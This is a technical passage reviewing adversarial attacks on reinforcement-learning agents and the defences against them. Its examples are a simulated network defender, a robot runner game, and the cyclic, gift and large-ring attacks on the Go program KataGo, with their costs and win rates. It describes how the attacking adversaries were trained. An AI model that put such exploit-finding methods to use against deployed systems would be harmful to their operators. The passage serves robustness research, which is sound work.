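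*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without noise in a computer security experiment. The defender watches for alerts on a simulated network and can shut down machines or restrict connections, at a cost. One defender trained with perfect alerts and another with false and missed alerts, each at a rate of 1 per cent, which meant about three false alerts per time step. Both trained against three simple attackers, which explored the network at random or in a fixed order. The table shows the average total cost of attacks and defensive measures when the defenders faced these attackers on a larger network.

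| Defender | Perfect alerts | Noisy alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81,009 | 81,336 |
| Simple hand-written rule | 6,147 | 61,653 |
| Trained without noise | 6,501 | 62,453 |
| Trained with noise | 9,614 | 60,355 |

Training with noise, rather than on perfect alerts, increased the cost by 48 per cent when the alerts were perfect and reduced it by about 3 per cent when they were noisy. Nyberg and colleagues then tested the defenders against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which tended to take a quicker route with fewer steps that could trigger an alert. Every defender did worse against it, but the one trained with noise still had the best average result.

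The alerts in that test were also noisy, which suited the noise-trained defender. The attacker was new to the defenders but had not trained against them, so the test doesn't show how they would fare against an adaptive attack. The noise also represents a real fault, because the network behind the simulation produces false alerts. It makes sense to train a defender for errors it will meet anyway, but the results with perfect alerts don't support adding errors to a reliable system.

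## Adversarial training and other defences in robot games and Go

Noisy or varied practice opponents may never expose an agent's particular weakness. A defender can instead train an adversary to find that weakness, then train the agent against the adversary. In robot games and in Go, agents trained this way have learned to beat the adversary they practised against, but new adversaries have beaten them.

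### Fine-tuning the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary beat the runner by lying on the ground in a contorted pose. They *fine-tuned* the runner, meaning they trained the finished network further, against the frozen adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent.

One runner trained only against the adversary and lost the ability to play against the normal blocker. Another trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. It also resisted the adversary, but the normal blocker won 57 per cent of games against it, up from 48 per cent before fine-tuning. Masking the runner had raised the normal blocker's win rate much more, to 78 per cent.

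Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each fine-tuned runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, so fine-tuning did not lower the win rate an attacker could reach. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had made it fall without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning protects against attacks that rely on confusing the victim. This is plausible, but the new adversaries may have learned tripping first, and other confusing poses could still work. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was already vulnerable to tripping.

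### Training towards the most robust policy

Guo and colleagues' PATROL method is meant to protect against every adversarial policy instead of one at a time. It treats robust training as a search for a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, where the agent's exploitability is zero. Training that stops slightly short of this still gives a useful guarantee. For example, if an optimal runner could guarantee winning half its games, a runner that fell 5 percentage points short of that guarantee would still win at least 45 per cent against any blocker.

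Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the performance of agents trained with PATROL and report that these agents were more robust than agents trained with earlier methods. However, nobody can measure exactly how close a trained network is to equilibrium in a complex game.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a guarantee for a form of adversarial training. They allow for an attacker with only partial control of the opponent. At each step the opponent follows the attacker's policy $\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat{\pi}$ otherwise. The victim's exploitability is its loss against the worst such opponent,

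$$\text{Expl}(\pi_v) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V\big(\pi_v,\ (1-\varepsilon)\hat{\pi} + \varepsilon\pi_\alpha\big),$$

where $V$ is the victim's expected score. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the attacker full control, as in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues.

They also show that such an attack can change the victim's score by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. This bound is very loose in long games. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible score is 100 and the bound is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so the bound is useless to the defender once the attacker controls more than 0.5 per cent of the opponent's moves.

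The training method is more useful. If the victim and the adversary learn at the same speed, they can cycle through the same strategies, as simple self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues avoid this by making the adversary learn much faster. In the ideal version, the adversary finds its best response before each small update to the victim. In the practical version, both update at every step, but the adversary's updates are far larger, so the victim always trains against something close to its worst opponent.

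For both versions, they prove that the average exploitability of the victim's policies during training comes within any chosen distance $\delta$ of the lowest possible value. The ideal version needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta^2$, times a factor that depends on the game's size. In the practical version, the victim's step size is proportional to $\delta^8$ and the adversary's to $\delta^4$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this would make the victim's steps roughly 10,000 times smaller than the adversary's.

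The proof assumes that a policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, as in a table. Neural networks don't do this, and no computer could store such a table for Go. The proof also requires starting positions that give the players a reasonable chance of reaching the states that matter.

The experiments went beyond these assumptions. In Kuhn poker, a game small enough to search completely, the ideal version reached the lowest exploitability, and the practical version came close when the two speeds differed enough. In a sumo game between simulated robots, Liu and colleagues froze the trained victims and trained a new attacker against each one. Victims trained at two speeds held up better than those trained by self-play, by adversarial training at a single speed, or by *fictitious play*, in which each side learns to beat the average of the other's past policies.

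### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an attack that exploits a mistake KataGo makes about which groups are safe. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and usually loses the game when the adversary captures the ring.

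This *cyclic attack* won 97 per cent of games against a KataGo network from 2022 that examined 4,096 positions, or visits, before each move. Even at 10 million visits, the attack won 72 per cent. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who could usually escape the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

The adversary also searches ahead before each move. An ordinary Go engine uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, but the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker must therefore be able to run that network on positions of its choice, but doesn't need to see the weights. The adversary trains first against weaker versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as its win rate rises.

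This training made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), then abruptly produced a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. A defence that has survived a long attack may therefore still fail if the attack continues slightly longer.

### The randomness KataGo already had

KataGo had trained with a good deal of randomness before anyone found the cyclic attack. David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the original training process. Before each move, KataGo explores a tree of possible continuations, guided by a network that gives every legal move a probability. In many of the training searches, KataGo adds noise to these probabilities at the *root* of the tree, which is the current position:

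$$P(c) = 0.75\,P_{\text{raw}}(c) + 0.25\,\eta(c).$$

Here $P_{\text{raw}}(c)$ is the network's probability for move $c$, and $\eta$ is a random set of probabilities that puts most of its weight on a small fraction of the legal moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 per cent and the noise gives it 20 per cent, the combined probability is about 5 per cent. The search then examines a move it would otherwise have ignored.

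The noise is meant to help discover good moves, and KataGo doesn't learn to play noisily as a result. Wu notes that the great majority of moves suggested by the noise are bad. Before the network learns from the search, the training process therefore removes the extra attention these moves received, unless the search found them to be good.

Several other parts of self-play are random too. KataGo searches thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns and briefly on the rest. On a full-sized board, it draws an average of about 14 opening moves directly from the network's probabilities and chooses later moves with some randomness. The board size, some of the rules and the points that compensate the second player also vary. In about 5 per cent of games, KataGo creates an unusual opening by picking the best of 3 to 10 random moves.

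In 2.5 per cent of positions, KataGo also tries an alternative move as a side branch of the game. It draws most of these moves from the network's probabilities, but about one in twenty is chosen uniformly at random. Wu included such variations mainly to make KataGo better at analysing amateur games, where both players make mistakes that strong players would not. Wu expected the variations to have little effect on KataGo's strength.

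This variety did not prevent the cyclic weakness. A ring takes many moves to build and surround, but the side branches, like random moves by a practice opponent, seldom lead far from normal play. Only a quarter of them continue for another move, and a quarter of those for one more, so a branch with 20 alternative moves in a row would occur about once in 275 billion branches.

However, KataGo's history is not a controlled test of noise as a defence, because nobody seems to have trained a comparable network without the randomness and attacked both. The randomness may still have removed other weaknesses or made the cyclic attack harder to find. KataGo also switches off the root noise in the matches that decide whether a new network replaces the old one.

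Root noise also differs from noise in the inputs or weights. It changes which moves the search examines first, but the network still evaluates each position using the exact board and its exact weights. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, examining different moves helps only if the search goes far enough to reach the capture.

### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-written positions that resembled the cyclic attack. They later added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. These positions eventually stopped KataGo from losing to the original adversary, which a much larger amount of random variety had not done.

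Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tested whether KataGo had learned to handle cyclic attacks in general. They fine-tuned the original adversary against the defended network. Its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent with only a slight change of strategy, and the fine-tuning used 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. They don't say how many visits KataGo had in those games, which matters because deeper search helps. One of their cyclic adversaries won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but only 27 per cent at 65,536.

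A second adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where KataGo would then need to capture one stone back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group that KataGo had effectively captured survives. This *gift attack* won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, although the network is already superhuman at 64. Its success fell sharply when KataGo searched more deeply.

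KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack no longer won any of its 200 test games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned another adversary that builds a larger ring, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May network at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the May network.

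People can use these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the large-ring attack and then beat the December 2023 network without computer help. He needed three attempts, with KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In these experiments the developers learned about each new attack only after someone else had found it. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more systematic defence of nine training rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normal Go.

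With 256 visits, KataGo always soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it was practising against, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. Still, it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though a careful amateur would easily beat these adversaries.

After the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained a last adversary against the final network. It won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It still used a ring, but the group inside had a different shape. A human who knew how to stop one version of the attack would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but KataGo's training against one version did not carry over to the next.

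The last adversary had an advantage because it had trained alongside KataGo through every round. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries against only the final network. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent respectively at 4,096. Nine rounds of training therefore seem to have made it harder for a new adversary to find an attack that works against deep search. But the last adversary's results show that the weakness still exists at high visits, and the new adversaries might have found it with more training.

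The defence made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the final network lost 66 per cent of games to the network it started from, although both are far stronger than any human. Finding attacks took about 5,100 GPU-days in total, compared with about 280 for training KataGo to resist them. Finding attacks with less compute would therefore allow many more rounds.

### Changing the network

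KataGo and most other strong Go programs use *convolutional* networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Each layer of a *transformer* can combine information from the whole board, so a transformer might recognise a ring more easily.

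Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, entirely through self-play. It reached the level of a top professional and won two of its three games against professional players. But when they fine-tuned the original cyclic adversary against it, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Without fine-tuning, the adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, still won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

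The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. However, a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues think the gaps left by self-play are a likely cause.

A network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks has given more promising results, though in a weaker test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a ten-block convolutional network with ResTNet, which replaces some of those blocks with transformer blocks. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The test used 24 positions from games in which the cyclic adversary had attacked KataGo, each with a ring already on the board. Over 720 games from these positions, the adversary beat the convolutional network 70 per cent of the time and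 ResTNet 24 per cent of the time.

ResTNet also judged more accurately which stones in the rings would survive, and won more games against ordinary opponents, so the extra robustness did not make it weaker. But the test used a fixed adversary trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against ResTNet. KataGo's defences had also looked good against old adversaries, so ResTNet may still be vulnerable to a new one.

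The convolutional network had never trained by self-play, yet it lost most of its games from these positions, so self-play is probably not the whole explanation. Human games may contain too few rings for a network to learn about them. The test may also exaggerate the weakness, because the adversary did not have to build the ring itself.

### Defences that respond to an attacker

All these defences leave KataGo frozen while the attacker trains, so the attacker faces a fixed single-player problem. *Online* or *stateful* defences would change that by using earlier games to respond to an attack in progress. Tseng and colleagues suggest such defences but did not test any. For example, a Go server could notice that one account keeps steering games towards the same strange shape, and then block the account or train the network on those games.

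This would work best for a program that players can reach only through the server. Anyone can download KataGo, so an attacker can train against a private copy and use the finished attack online. The server would record nothing suspicious until the attacker started winning.

In May 2024 KataGo's developers began to release larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on them since, so it is unclear how vulnerable KataGo was in 2025 and 2026. The earlier networks are a reason for caution, because each update stopped the known attacks but then lost to a new adversary.

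### Comparing defences by the cost of an attack

An attacker eventually beat every defended version of KataGo, but the defences can still be compared by how much computation they add to an attack. Tseng and colleagues define *training-compute robustness* as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less computation might exist.

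The table gives their estimates. The computation for each attack includes training any earlier adversary it started from, and the next column compares this total with the computation used to train the victim. KataGo had 4,096 visits except in the last row, where the transformer had 65,536.

| Victim | Attack cost (GPU-days) | Share of victim's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
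| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| Nine rounds of training | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |
| Vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% | 78% |

The nine rounds had the largest effect among the KataGo networks. The attack on the resulting network took more than three times as much compute as the original attack and won fewer games. The results for hand-written positions don't show a steady improvement, since the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took less compute and won more often than the one that beat the December 2023 network.

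The 467 per cent for the transformer is misleading because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and most of the attack's compute went into training the original adversary against KataGo. Fine-tuning that adversary against the transformer took 409 GPU-days. An attacker could also have trained a similar transformer for about 563 GPU-days and expected to win about half the games, so the listed attack probably used far more compute than a successful attack needed.

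Researchers could use the same measure to compare noise with these defences. They could add noise to the inputs or weights of one of these networks and train an adversary against the noisy version, using the same starting adversary and training method as for the version without noise. They would then compare how many GPU-days the adversary needs to win, say, half its games against each version. Stopping at a fixed amount of training would be less informative, because noise might only delay the attack.

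Suppose an early version of a trick wins 50 per cent of games against the ordinary network but only 5 per cent against the noisy one. An adversary that keeps trying the trick will need an average of 2 games to get its first win without noise and 20 games with it. Noise would slow this stage of training about tenfold, but the adversary could still learn from its wins and look for a more reliable version of the trick.

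The comparison would also have to account for the defender's extra computation. If KataGo evaluated five noisy copies of every position and averaged the results, each visit would take about five times as much computation. A fair test would therefore compare the noisy network with an ordinary network given five times as many visits, since deeper search is itself a partial defence. The noisy network would also need to play ordinary opponents, to measure any loss of general strength.
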